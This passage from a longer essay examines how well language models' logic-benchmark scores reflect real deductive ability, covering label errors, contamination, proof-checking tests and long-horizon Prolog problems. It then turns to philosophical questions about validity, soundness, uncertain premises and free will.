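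Canoğlu and Qara left out 22 faulty items when they tested models on FOLIO, but their test probably still contained others. Olausson and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the 182 items that remained after their own check. It answered each one twice, once by reasoning in English and once by translating the problem for a theorem prover. Both methods failed on 21 items, and the researchers found that 16 of these were ambiguous or incorrectly specified.

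A later cleaned version suggests a much lower error rate. Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, used a theorem prover to check 203 conclusions. It confirmed the official label for 154 immediately and for 10 more after language models repaired the formulas, leaving 39 unresolved. The researchers put potential label errors at 1.5%, or about three items. However, their procedure kept repairing formulas until they produced the official label, so it was poorly suited to finding wrong labels. Brunello and colleagues had people compare the labels with the English, so their count of 17 is the better guide, though they expect further checking to change their figures slightly.

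### Scoring higher than a perfect reasoner

Suppose 17 of 203 labels are wrong. A perfect reasoner would answer every item correctly but lose credit on those 17, scoring 186 out of 203, or 91.6%.

Suppose a model scores 95%, which means that 193 of its answers match the key. At most 186 of these can be on correctly labelled items, so the model must have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least seven items.

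If some of a test's official answers are wrong, a model could rank above a perfect reasoner without reasoning well. It might make the same mistake as the people who wrote the test, perhaps by relying on background knowledge that the story in the question doesn't supply. It might also have guessed the official answer or seen it during training.

If only three of FOLIO's labels are wrong, a perfect reasoner scores 98.5% and a score of 95% is not suspicious. How we interpret a score in the nineties therefore depends on which audit we believe.

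Label errors also lower the scores of good but imperfect models. With 17 wrong labels, a model that gives the right answer 95% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would score about 87%. Label errors may explain some of the points that Canoğlu and Qara's models lost on FOLIO, but probably not all, since even the best model scored below 87%.

### Sampling error

A test contains only some of the problems that it could have contained, and a model may be lucky or unlucky in the selection. If a model gets 197 out of 203 items right, its score is 97.0%. To find the range of underlying accuracies that fit this result, we can use the Wilson interval, the formula with which McGinness and Baumgartner calculated what guessing could produce on PrOntoQA. With *k* right answers out of *n*, it is:

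(*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) ÷ (*n* + *z*²)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 197 right answers out of 203, the formula gives (198.9 ± 5.1) ÷ 206.8, or 93.7% to 98.6%. A model at the bottom of this range makes more than four times as many mistakes as one at the top. Even for a perfect score, such as o3's 123 out of 123 on PrOntoQA, the formula gives a range of 97.0% to 100%.

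The formula understates the uncertainty for FOLIO because it treats the items as independent. FOLIO has almost three conclusions for each story, and a model that misreads a story may get several of them wrong at once. The interval also covers only chance variation in which items were chosen, not errors in the labels. Adding more items with the same rate of label errors would narrow the interval without making the score more accurate.

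### Longer proofs

Small differences near the ceiling can become large on longer problems. Suppose a model gets 99% of the deepest ProofWriter problems in the last section right, which have depth 5, and that each step is equally likely to go wrong regardless of earlier steps. A proof of depth 50 is then like ten depth-5 proofs in a row, all of which must succeed, so the model's accuracy falls to 0.99^10, or about 90%.

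| Accuracy at depth 5 | Accuracy at depth 50 |
|---|---|
| 99.8% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 98% | 82% |
| 95% | 60% |

Two models that score 99.8% and 98% at depth 5 look almost equal, and a 200-item test couldn't reliably distinguish them. At depth 50, the lower-scoring model makes about nine times as many mistakes as the other.

The table assumes for simplicity that errors are independent. A reasoning model that rechecks its work can catch mistakes before they spoil the proof, and so do better than the table predicts. It could also do worse, because long problems often involve more choices between possible steps and require more lookahead. Only a test with deep proofs can show which effect is larger.

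### Correlations among strong models

To find out whether logical skill goes with philosophical judgment, one could test many models on both and correlate the scores. But if all the models score near the ceiling in logic, their logic scores vary little, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

Suppose the correlation is *r* among models of all abilities. A researcher then studies only strong models, whose logic scores have a standard deviation *u* times as large. If the relationship is linear, and judgment scores scatter around it equally at every level, the correlation among the strong models is:

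*r*′ = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With a correlation of 0.7 and a spread one fifth as wide, the correlation falls to 0.14 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.19. A researcher would need roughly 200 models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small, and there aren't that many leading models.

Sampling error reduces the expected correlation further. A score of 97% on 203 items has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, much of the variation in their observed scores is noise, and the expected correlation falls from 0.19 to about 0.12.

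If the best models' logic scores were almost unrelated to their philosophical judgment, the two abilities could still be closely linked across models in general, though the weak correlation wouldn't be evidence for that link. To find out whether they are linked, researchers would have to include weaker models or use a harder logic test.

### Contamination

Deveci and Ataman write that nobody generally knows whether a test became saturated because models improved or because of contamination, meaning that the training data included test material. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes two forms of contamination. In test-data contamination, the model has trained on the test items or near copies, so it may remember the answers. In task contamination, it has trained on other examples of the same task. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth,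 whereas one that has seen 10,000 may be able to follow a familiar pattern. Task contamination is probably common on logic tests, since developers train reasoning models on large numbers of logic puzzles.

Outsiders can search for copies of test items only if a developer publishes its training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles in the published reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3, although the developers had tried to filter out test items. They have since fixed the error. Despite these copies, the small version of Olmo 3 tested in the paper solved only 36.9% of the puzzles, so training on a test's items doesn't guarantee a high score.

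Spiesberger and colleagues then trained the model further on half of the ZebraLogic puzzles, using solutions written by a stronger model. The trained model's score rose by 11.5 points on that half and by 6.5 points on the other half, but didn't change on a set of science questions. They call this "shallow generalization", meaning the model gets better at the test but not at related tests.

The ZebraLogic result is weak evidence for this. Many of the supposedly unseen puzzles had already been in Olmo 3's training data, and a model could become better at logic without learning any science. The researchers found a larger effect on MuSR, a test based on short stories such as murder mysteries. They had not found MuSR in the training data. Training on half of MuSR, or on rewritten versions of that half, raised the score from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. The score on another set of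 detective puzzles stayed flat, but it was already close to chance, so those puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement.

The MuSR result matters because the usual defence against contamination is to test models on new items. A model can't remember the answers to new items, but it can still benefit from practice on the same kind of item.

### Fresh, renamed and altered puzzles

Some researchers have looked for test-data contamination and found none. Olausson and colleagues searched the training data of StarCoder+, an open model from 2023, and found neither FOLIO nor ProofWriter. McGinness and Baumgartner worried that near-perfect scores on PrOntoQA might come from familiarity with the test, even though a program generates new problems each time. They replaced every name and category with one the test doesn't normally use, changing "animal" to "angel", for example. With each of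 four prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 99.3% on the new problems and did no worse than on the originals.

One small model, Falcon3 10B, did worse when the words changed. It translated problems for the automatic prover Z3, and the combined system's score fell from 99.7% to 93.0%. Z3 did all the deduction, so the drop must reflect worse translation of unfamiliar vocabulary rather than worse logic.

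Models may do well on famous puzzles by recalling the solutions, which appear all over the internet. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, disguised two well-known grid puzzles by changing their words and found that models did drastically worse. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, rewrote 25 familiar puzzles as 149 variants that also had different solutions. The best of the 11 models they tested were almost perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants, often repeating the original solution.

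In a famous puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. He can't leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings. If the boat could instead hold everything at once, the answer would be one crossing. A model that still answers seven is repeating the memorized answer to the original puzzle instead of reasoning about the new one.

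Such a mistake doesn't show that the model can't solve the changed puzzle. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a test of this with o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models. The researchers made easy versions of well-known puzzles, then rewrote those versions so they no longer resembled the originals. Every model did better on the rewritten versions. Familiar wording had triggered the wrong solution, so memorization had raised scores on the original puzzles and lowered them on the first easy versions.

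A model can also memorize puzzles while learning to solve them. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained two language models on knights-and-knaves puzzles, then made small changes to the puzzles that altered the solutions. Their memorization score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves originally but doesn't solve consistently after such changes. For example, a model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 60 of those 90 after the changes, scores 0.3.

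On the training puzzles with eight characters, the score was about 0.5, which suggests heavy memorization. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models got almost everything wrong. But training on puzzles with a given number of characters generally improved their performance on puzzles with more or fewer characters, which they couldn't have memorized. So the models had learned something about how to solve the puzzles, as well as memorizing many of the answers.

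## Whether right answers show deductive ability

If a model gets nearly every item on a logic test right, the official answers are correct, and the model hasn't seen the items before, we can trust its verdicts on problems of that kind. But each verdict is a single word, and deduction involves more than choosing the right one.

The argument "Everyone admires someone, so there is someone whom everyone admires" is invalid. Showing this takes a countermodel, such as a world of two people who each admire only the other, while showing that an argument is valid takes a proof. Someone who sees why the inference fails should also avoid making it in the middle of a long proof about something else. A reasoning model might judge the argument correctly but be unable to do any of these other things, so some researchers test them separately.

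### Recognizing validity and building countermodels

*LogicSkills* has 1,500 problems. In 600 of them, the model reads some premises and six possible conclusions and picks whatever follows. In another 600, it translates a sentence into first-order logic. Both sets are half in English and half in nonsense words. In the remaining 300, the model gets an invalid argument, already written in symbols, and has to build a countermodel with three objects. Rabern and colleagues gave these problems to nine models in July and August 2025. The table below shows five of the results, using the better of each model's English and nonsense-word scores for the first two tasks.

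| Model | Released | Picking valid conclusions | Translation | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 87% | 74% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 86% | 69% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 96% | 76% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 97% | 85% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 96% | 79% | 13% |

(The paper gives 89% for Qwen3-32B's countermodels, but its own count is 261 out of 300.)

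Building a countermodel usually means searching through many possibilities. With three objects, there are 8 ways to choose which of them are raths and 512 ways to choose which of them admire which. An argument with three predicates like "is a rath", one like "admires" and one name has 8³ × 512 × 3 = 786,432 interpretations. The model has to find one that makes every premise true and the conclusion false. In 73% of the failed attempts, the answer was well formed but wasn't a countermodel, usually because it made a premise false. The others were incomplete or malformed, so formatting problems explain at most 27% of the failures.

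The models' mistakes about validity followed a similar pattern. In 58% of the wrong answers, the model picked the right conclusion along with others that don't follow. So these models were better at recognizing valid conclusions than at rejecting invalid ones.

Rabern and colleagues conclude that language models get good results without using the methods logic relies on. Qwen3-32B is a reason not to generalize this to all language models. This fairly small reasoning model wrote chains of thought that were on average 7.5 times as long as those of the other models. The length probably helped, because a model with room to write can try an interpretation, check whether the premises come out true and revise the interpretation if one doesn't. But Qwen3-32B was also trained differently, and a single exception can't show which difference mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason at length, but the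 paper doesn't report whether the researchers turned that mode on, so its 13% may understate what it could do.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning that models wrote before answering. They gave ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini (both 2025), 1,083 problems from FOLIO, ProofWriter and a version of PrOntoQA. GPT-4o translated each written step into first-order logic. An automated theorem prover then checked whether the step followed from the premises, and whether the correct steps were enough to prove the answer.

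Models reached some right answers without valid reasoning. When asked whether Fiona is not big, GPT-3.5 Turbo proved that Anne is big, then answered "true", which happened to be correct. A small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 stated without justification that Sally was a "gorpus", a step its proof required.

On the PrOntoQA problems, reasoning models got about as many answers right as the other models did, but their proofs were valid much more often. Over 96% of DeepSeek-R1's proofs were flawless.

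On FOLIO, flawed steps were more common for every model, but this result is less reliable. The prover couldn't evaluate 32% of the FOLIO responses, mostly because of bad translations. In other cases, a bad translation made a good step look wrong. For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet. GPT-4o translated this as "all dogs are pets", which the premises didn't support, so the prover flagged it. Some FOLIO stories also depend on background knowledge that the premises leave out. Right answers on FOLIO sometimes rest on flawed reasoning, but the study doesn't establish how often.

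If a problem has a solution that a program can check, no translation is needed. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, gave seven open models lists of conditions that each offer two alternatives, such as "Ann stays home or Ben comes". The model has to decide whether all the conditions can hold together and, if so, describe a case in which they do. Here is a small list that has no solution:

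1. If Ann comes, Ben comes.
2. If Ben comes, Ann stays home.
3. If Ann stays home, Cal comes.
4. If Cal comes, Ann comes.

If Ann comes, the first two conditions imply that she stays home. If she stays home, the other two imply that she comes.

On one type of problem with 50 conditions, GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025) correctly answered that a solution existed all 60 times, but only five of its solutions worked. Every problem of this type has a solution, so a model that always said "yes" would also have scored 100%. Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) came close to doing that, answering "yes" on 88% of the problems that had no solution.

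### Writing complete proofs

A model can't guess its way through a whole proof if a program checks every line. ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks that Arkoudas and Batzoglou introduced in a 2026 paper, is based on this idea. Models have to write proofs, find errors in faulty ones and fill in the missing parts of others. The problems involve only equations and propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". They use letters instead of words, so knowledge of a subject can't help.

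Three of the tasks give a good picture of how far models have come:

- **Easy proofs.** These 400 problems usually involve no more than three basic statements, and most have proofs of under 40 lines.
- **Hard proofs.** These 300 problems come from eight families, several of them known to be difficult for automatic provers as well.
- **Hilbert proofs.** These 200 problems are short, but the model may use only three patterns for axioms and one rule, which takes us from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q".

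| Model | Released | Easy proofs | Hard proofs | Hilbert proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 15% | 1% | 2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 80% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 92% | 37% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 99% | 44% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 98% | 53% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 99% | 72% | 71% |

Small slips, such as omitting a bracket or confusing the left and right halves of an "and" statement, don't count against a model in these scores. Under strict marking, GPT-5.2's score on the easy proofs falls from 98% to 84%, and GPT-5's falls from 92% to 62%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think the lenient scores are a better measure of whether a model can find a proof. But they point out that the rules of the notation fit in a few pages of the prompt, and that failing to follow them is arguably another kind of reasoning failure.

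The hard problems are hard because their statements have to be considered together, not because they are long. For example, counting shows that four letters can't go into three boxes with no more than one letter in each. In propositional logic, this problem becomes 22 separate statements: four that place a given letter in box A, B or C, and 18 that rule out two given letters sharing a given box. None of the statements contains a number, and no two of them conflict. The contradiction appears only when all 22 are combined. The best models solved nearly all the problems that they could work through one link at a time, but no model solved 40% of the problems in one family that depends on this kind of hidden counting.

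Some answers also show signs of real insight. In more than a dozen of the 70 problems based on graph colouring, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out what the formulas encoded, even though they don't mention points, connections or colours. In one, it found four points that were all connected to each other and had only three colours available, and it built its proof around the fact that two of them would have to share a colour.

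Models improved quickly on all three tasks, and those released since February 2026 would probably do better still. But the Hilbert results show how unevenly deductive skill can develop. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99% on the easy proofs, yet under the Hilbert rules it couldn't prove "if A, then not not A", which Gemini 3.1 Pro proved in nine steps. On a further set of 50 longer Hilbert problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved six, GPT-5.2 three, and most of the other leading models none.

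Finding errors in proofs was easier for the best models, although overall accuracy overstates how well they did. Of the 300 proofs in one checking task, only 53 contained an error, so a model could score 82% by approving everything. GPT-5.2 scored 84%. It rejected 91% of the faulty proofs but found the error in only 64% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected all the faulty proofs and found the error in 88%.

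### Steps that a model rejects when it sees them alone

Many of the failed proofs contain surprisingly basic mistakes. In one, GPT-5.2 proved "A16 or A15" and immediately inferred A15. This is like learning that Ann is in Paris or Rome and concluding that she is in Rome. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred A4 from A10 and "if A4, then A10", which is the same mistake as in the argument about the pope.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou checked the hard proofs of nine leading models to test whether the models could recognize the errors they had made. They took one bad inference from each flawed proof and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected every one of these inferences and gave correct counterexamples. They also rated the errors as easy to spot, with averages between 1.15 and 1.74 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5.

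The researchers summarize this inconsistency in an Epistemic Stability Index. If *p* is the share of a model's 300 proofs that contain a step the model itself rejects, the index is:

ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5*p*) ÷ log 6

The index is 1 if there are no such proofs and 0 if all the proofs are of this kind. Because of the logarithm, the first few inconsistencies lower it the most. GPT-5.2 wrote 58 such proofs, so *p* is 0.193 and its index is 1 − log 1.967 ÷ log 6, or about 0.62.

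| Model | Proofs with a step the model rejects | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 (19%) | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 (20%) | 0.61 |
| o3 | 79 (26%) | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 (30%) | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 160 (53%) | 0.27 |

The index is easy to misread as a probability. The paper does so when it puts the chance that one of GPT-5.2's proofs conflicts with the model's own judgments at nearly 40% instead of 19%.

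The index also depends on how a model fails. o3 has a better index than Claude Opus 4.5, although it solved only half as many of the problems. In many of its failures, o3 gave up or wrongly declared that no proof existed, which left no steps to reject. The researchers also asked the models only about steps that were wrong, so the index overstates the models' consistency if they would also reject some of their correct steps.

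Even so, GPT-5.2 has the relevant knowledge and applies it unreliably. It handles "or" correctly when asked about it directly, but not on every line of a long proof. A student who always infers "q" from "p or q", by contrast, hasn't understood "or". Unreliability is more hopeful than ignorance, because a model that checked each of its steps separately could catch many of these errors.

### Longer problems and changes in presentation

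Most logic tests need fewer than ten steps. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026 on problems with a depth of up to 22. They wrote the problems in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. In one example, an employee may use a computer system if she has approval for it and has completed security training. She has approval if the system is authorized and her own status is verified, and so on down to basic facts. The model has to say whether the program proves that Alice may use a particular system, so guessing scores 50%. Only one rule could establish each conclusion, so the model never has to choose between rules.

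All eight models were close to perfect on the shallowest problems, but most were not much better than chance beyond a depth of 10. Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) stayed accurate until about depth 12 and was near chance by depth 22. GPT-5.5 (also April 2026) did best, staying accurate up to depth 16 and then falling to 67% at depth 20.

The problems are larger than these depths suggest. Most rules have several conditions, each with a rule of its own, so a typical problem at depth 22 has about 2,400 rules, all needed for the proof. The problem alone takes up 62,000 tokens, and most of the models could write at most 64,000, barely enough to go through everything once. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, too few to go through a problem this large. Their low scores on the largest problems are therefore weak evidence that they can't follow the rules,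 and better evidence that they won't carry out thousands of routine steps unless made to.

The errors at depth 10 are harder to attribute to length. Those problems have only about 95 rules, and four open models still averaged 70% on them. These models also answered questions of different depths about the same programs, each about 2,600 tokens long. They were right 86% of the time when a single fact settled the question and 68% of the time at depth 10. On single-fact questions about very short programs, they were right 99% of the time. So the length of the text and the depth of the proof each cause errors.

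As in Canoğlu and Qara's tests, the models mostly went wrong by missing proofs that existed. This tendency also led to some right answers that didn't come from correct deduction. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 of the 100 unprovable statements unprovable, but the summary of its reasoning mentioned the fact that was missing in only 34 of those cases. In 21 cases, the summary listed as missing a fact that the program does establish. OpenAI doesn't publish the full chain of thought, so the reasoning may have been somewhat better than the summaries.

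Weaker models start to fail at lower levels of complexity, often suddenly. In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested small open models as well as GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek V3.1 (both 2025). As the problems became more complex, accuracy stayed level at first and then dropped sharply, eventually to about the level of guessing. A high score on easy problems can't be used to predict where such a drop will come.

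A reliable reasoner should also be unaffected by changes that make no logical difference, but Es-sebbani and colleagues found that the open models they tested were affected. Reordering the conditions changed accuracy, sometimes improving it. Adding irrelevant conditions usually lowered it. Rewriting each condition as a paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Each paragraph still expressed a simple choice, such as "the butler is innocent or the detective is the murderer", but the models had to extract it from the prose.

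Irrelevant material affects stronger models less. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 2,880 problems in which they could separately adjust the depth, the number of "and"s and "or"s, and the number of irrelevant rules. Increasing any of these made the problems harder, but extra irrelevant rules affected the performance of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 (both early 2026) less than that of the other models.

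### Believable conclusions

People tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Someone with a strong belief bias would reject the valid argument that all toasters are time machines and accept the invalid argument that John Paul II is a pope. This would be a serious weakness in philosophy, where people often have firm views about the conclusion before they hear the argument.

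Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues reported the same tendency in language models (*Language Models, like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks*, 2024), and Al-Negheimish and colleagues used Prolog instead of English partly to avoid it. But that work came before today's reasoning models.

There is some evidence that reasoning models do better. The PrOntoQA problems on which o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% in mid-2025 had deliberately false premises, and both models accepted absurd conclusions whenever the premises implied them. However, the premises in PrOntoQA either prove or disprove every statement. The test therefore never presents a believable conclusion that the premises leave undecided, which is the kind that misleads people in the pope argument.

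*LogicSkills* includes conclusions that don't follow, and the models did about as well in English (81%) as in nonsense words (83%). This is only weak evidence that prior beliefs don't bias the models' answers, because the English sentences are about things no one has prior beliefs about, such as whether every monkey kicked a donkey.

The *QMFOL* problems come closer to ordinary subjects. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues used the same logical structures in problems about food, animals, universities and mathematics, and the models' accuracy varied with the topic. So content still matters in 2026. It's unclear whether belief is the reason, though, because a language model wrote the texts and may have written more clearly about some topics. A direct test would pair both valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions, keeping the wording as similar as possible. A model biased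 by belief would do worst on invalid arguments with believable conclusions and valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

### Theorems proved by AI

Evidence of what these systems can do now goes beyond tests. In 2026, AI systems proved major theorems that had been open problems. Some of the proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean, so a program can check every step.

These results make the most sweeping doubts about deduction in AI implausible for the best systems. It was reasonable in 2025 to suspect that language models only imitate the surface of logical reasoning, or that they face some inherent limit on its complexity. But a model can't have memorized the proof of an open problem, because no proof was known, and guessing the verdict can't produce a machine-checked proof, because every step has to be valid. The theorems are also much better evidence of deductive ability than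 any score on PrOntoQA or FOLIO.

We can't tell from a correct published proof how often the system that produced it makes mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof on each attempt, and a program discards all the incorrect ones. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of having at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. The published proof would be correct even though about 99% of the attempts had failed.

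ProofGrid shows that how much a model can prove is different from how reliable its steps are. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved many more of the hard problems than GPT-5.2, but the researchers estimated that about one in 40 lines of its proofs contained a logical error, compared with one in 110 for GPT-5.2. Part of this gap may be due to Gemini 3.1 Pro's tidier notation, which let the checking program examine more of its lines.

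We can also infer little about weaker models from the theorems. The lightweight models that Canoğlu and Qara tested in November 2026 still missed many proofs of six to nine steps.

How much a model's errors matter depends on the use. A mathematician can run a model's proofs through the proof checker Lean and ignore the ones that fail, so one success is enough. Someone who asks a model whether an argument about free will is valid usually gets a single answer in ordinary prose, with no program to check it. For that person, the model's error rate on routine steps matters more than the hardest theorem it has proved.

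## Validity, soundness and the choice of premises

A hypothetical model with perfect deduction could determine whether any conclusion follows from any premises, and whether any set of claims could all be true together. No real program could do all of this. Even the hypothetical model could identify only which arguments are valid, not which are sound, because logic alone can establish that a premise is true only in special cases, such as "it is raining or it isn't".

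### Running an argument backwards

People can respond to a valid argument by accepting its premises and therefore its conclusion, or by rejecting a premise because they are surer that the conclusion is false than that the premises are all true.

The English philosopher G. E. Moore did this to scepticism, the view that we can't know whether anything exists outside our minds. Moore (1962), in *Proof of an External World*, holds up one hand and then the other, and concludes that two hands exist and therefore that external objects do. He insists that this is a rigorous proof because the premise is different from the conclusion, he knows the premise is true, and the conclusion follows from it. He admits that he can't prove the premise, because he would first have to prove that he isn't dreaming, but he thinks we can know things we can't prove.

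Moore also used an example about a pencil, which Martin (1996), in *On Behalf of the Fool*, sets out as two opposing arguments. They share the premise that if Hume's principles are true, Moore doesn't know that his pencil exists. (Hume's principles are the strict limits that the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume placed on what we can learn from experience.)

- The sceptic argues that Hume's principles are true, so Moore doesn't know that the pencil exists.
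- Moore argues that he does know that the pencil exists, so Hume's principles are false.

Moore pointed out that the conclusion follows equally well in both arguments. He defended his own by comparing how certain he was of each argument's premises. He thought Bertrand Russell's doubts about the pencil depended on four assumptions. Moore accepted three of them and doubted the fourth, that induction and analogy never give us certain knowledge. But he was more certain that he knew the pencil was there than he was of any of the four, and he thought this was rational. He ended the essay by asking how anyone could decide whether it is more rational to be certain of this knowledge or of the assumptions, and he gave no answer.

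Elsewhere Moore did give a reason for favouring the pencil. He argued that a general principle about what people can never know has to rest on particular cases, so it can't be more certain than those cases are. Martin finds this fairly persuasive but raises another doubt. Evolution favours survival, and an animal that often flees from imaginary dangers may survive despite many false beliefs. So Martin argues that if evolution alone produced our minds, Moore can't be certain that they are reliable.

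As Martin notes, this objection has much the same form as the sceptic's argument, so Moore could also reject its conclusion and infer that one of its premises is false. Anyone can do this to any valid argument. Someone convinced that the Earth is flat can reject a premise of every argument for a round Earth without making a logical mistake. If Moore's reply is reasonable and the flat-earther's isn't, the difference is in how well supported the rejected premises are.

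### Four claims about free will

Philosophical problems often consist of several plausible claims that can't all be true. Here are four about free will:

1. Determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens.
2. If determinism is true, no one can ever act otherwise than they do.
3. People are responsible for an action only if they could have acted otherwise.
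4. People are responsible for some of their actions.

The first two claims imply that no one can ever act otherwise. Together with the third, they imply that no one is responsible for anything, which contradicts the fourth. Any three of the claims are therefore premises of a valid argument against the remaining one. Giving up any one claim removes the contradiction, and philosophers have defended giving up each of the four.

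| Claim given up | Who gives it up | What they then have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Determinism is true | Libertarians (unrelated to the political movement) | Why a choice that nothing fixed in advance isn't just luck |
| 2. Determinism rules out acting otherwise | Classical compatibilists | In what sense people could have done what the past and the laws ruled out |
| 3. Responsibility requires being able to act otherwise | Harry Frankfurt and his followers | What makes people responsible instead |
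| 4. People are responsible | Hard determinists | What becomes of blame, gratitude and punishment |

Moore suggested a way to give up the second claim. "She could have stayed" may just mean that she would have stayed if she had chosen to, which can be true even if determinism is true. Critics reply that someone terrified of dogs might stroke one if she chose to, yet be unable to make that choice.

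Frankfurt attacked the third claim with a thought experiment. A scientist has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will make him decide to commit a crime if he is about to decide against it. Jones decides to commit the crime on his own, so the device does nothing. He couldn't have decided otherwise, but he still seems responsible. Some critics answer that Jones did have an alternative, because he could at least have begun to lean the other way and set off the device.

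Physics is relevant to the first claim, though some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic and others aren't. No experiment seems able to settle the third.

Each of the four claims could be true or false, which makes 16 combinations. Logic rules out only the one in which all four are true. Our perfect deductive reasoner could list the other 15, but it would have no logical reason to prefer one to another.

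### How doubt about the premises adds up

Few people are certain of every premise in a philosophical argument. In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) asks what we should think about the conclusion of a valid argument if we believe the premises but aren't sure of them.

The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out much of the answer. Adams and Levine define the uncertainty of a claim, written *u* below, as the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion can't be greater than the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

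*u*(conclusion) ≤ *u*(premise 1) + *u*(premise 2) + … + *u*(premise *n*)

A valid argument's conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one premise is false is never greater than the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false.

Suppose a valid argument has ten premises, each 95% likely to be true. Their 5% uncertainties can add up to 50%, so the argument guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 50% likely.

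For example, suppose someone rolls a fair 20-sided die. The first premise is that it won't land on 1, the second that it won't land on 2, and so on up to 10. Each premise is 95% likely. Together they imply that the die will land on a number from 11 to 20, which is exactly 50% likely.

The conclusion is often more likely than the guaranteed minimum. If the ten premises are independent, the chance that all are true is about 60% (0.95^10), and the conclusion may be true even if some premise is false. If the premises are either all true or all false, the conclusion is at least 95% likely. But with 20 premises at 95% each, the guaranteed minimum is zero. A long philosophical argument can therefore be valid and have premises that each look safe, yet give little support to its conclusion.

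The same reasoning applies to the four claims about free will. At least one of them is false, so their uncertainties must add up to at least 1 and their probabilities to at most 3. Being 90% confident of each would be inconsistent, since that adds up to 3.6. But someone could be 75% confident of each, or 99% confident of any three and 3% confident of the other. The limit applies only to the total, so it doesn't help us decide which claim to doubt most.

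### What follows and what to believe

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that logic and reasoning are different subjects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* explains, he held that logic concerns relations between propositions, whereas a theory of reasoning concerns how people should form and revise their beliefs. It is tempting to connect the two with a simple rule, that people ought to believe whatever follows from their beliefs. The encyclopedia sets out four objections to this rule, most of them from Harman:

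- The conclusion may conflict with the evidence, in which case it is often better to give up a premise.
- Every belief has endless useless consequences. From "I am wearing blue socks" it follows that I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly, but there is no reason to spend time forming that belief.
- Some consequences are too hard to find. The shortest proof of a theorem in arithmetic might have more steps than there are protons in the visible universe.
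- Sometimes it seems reasonable to have beliefs that can't all be true.

The last objection comes from the preface paradox. A writer believes every claim in her carefully researched book. She also knows that books of this kind nearly always contain a mistake, so she believes at least one of her claims is false. Her beliefs are inconsistent, but it would be strange to tell her to give any of them up. If the book makes 300 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is about 5%.

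Looking for a better rule, John MacFarlane classified 18 candidates, which he called bridge principles because each links facts about what follows to what people should believe. Under the simple rule, people who believe the premises ought to believe the conclusion. An alternative is that people ought not to believe the premises while disbelieving the conclusion. They can obey this rule by accepting the conclusion or by giving up a premise, so they can argue backwards, as Moore did. Limiting the rule to consequences that people know about also deals with the impossibly long proofs, but it doesn't solve the preface paradox. MacFarlane accepts that the author faces a real conflict, because she ought to be consistent and ought to admit that she makes mistakes, but can't do both.

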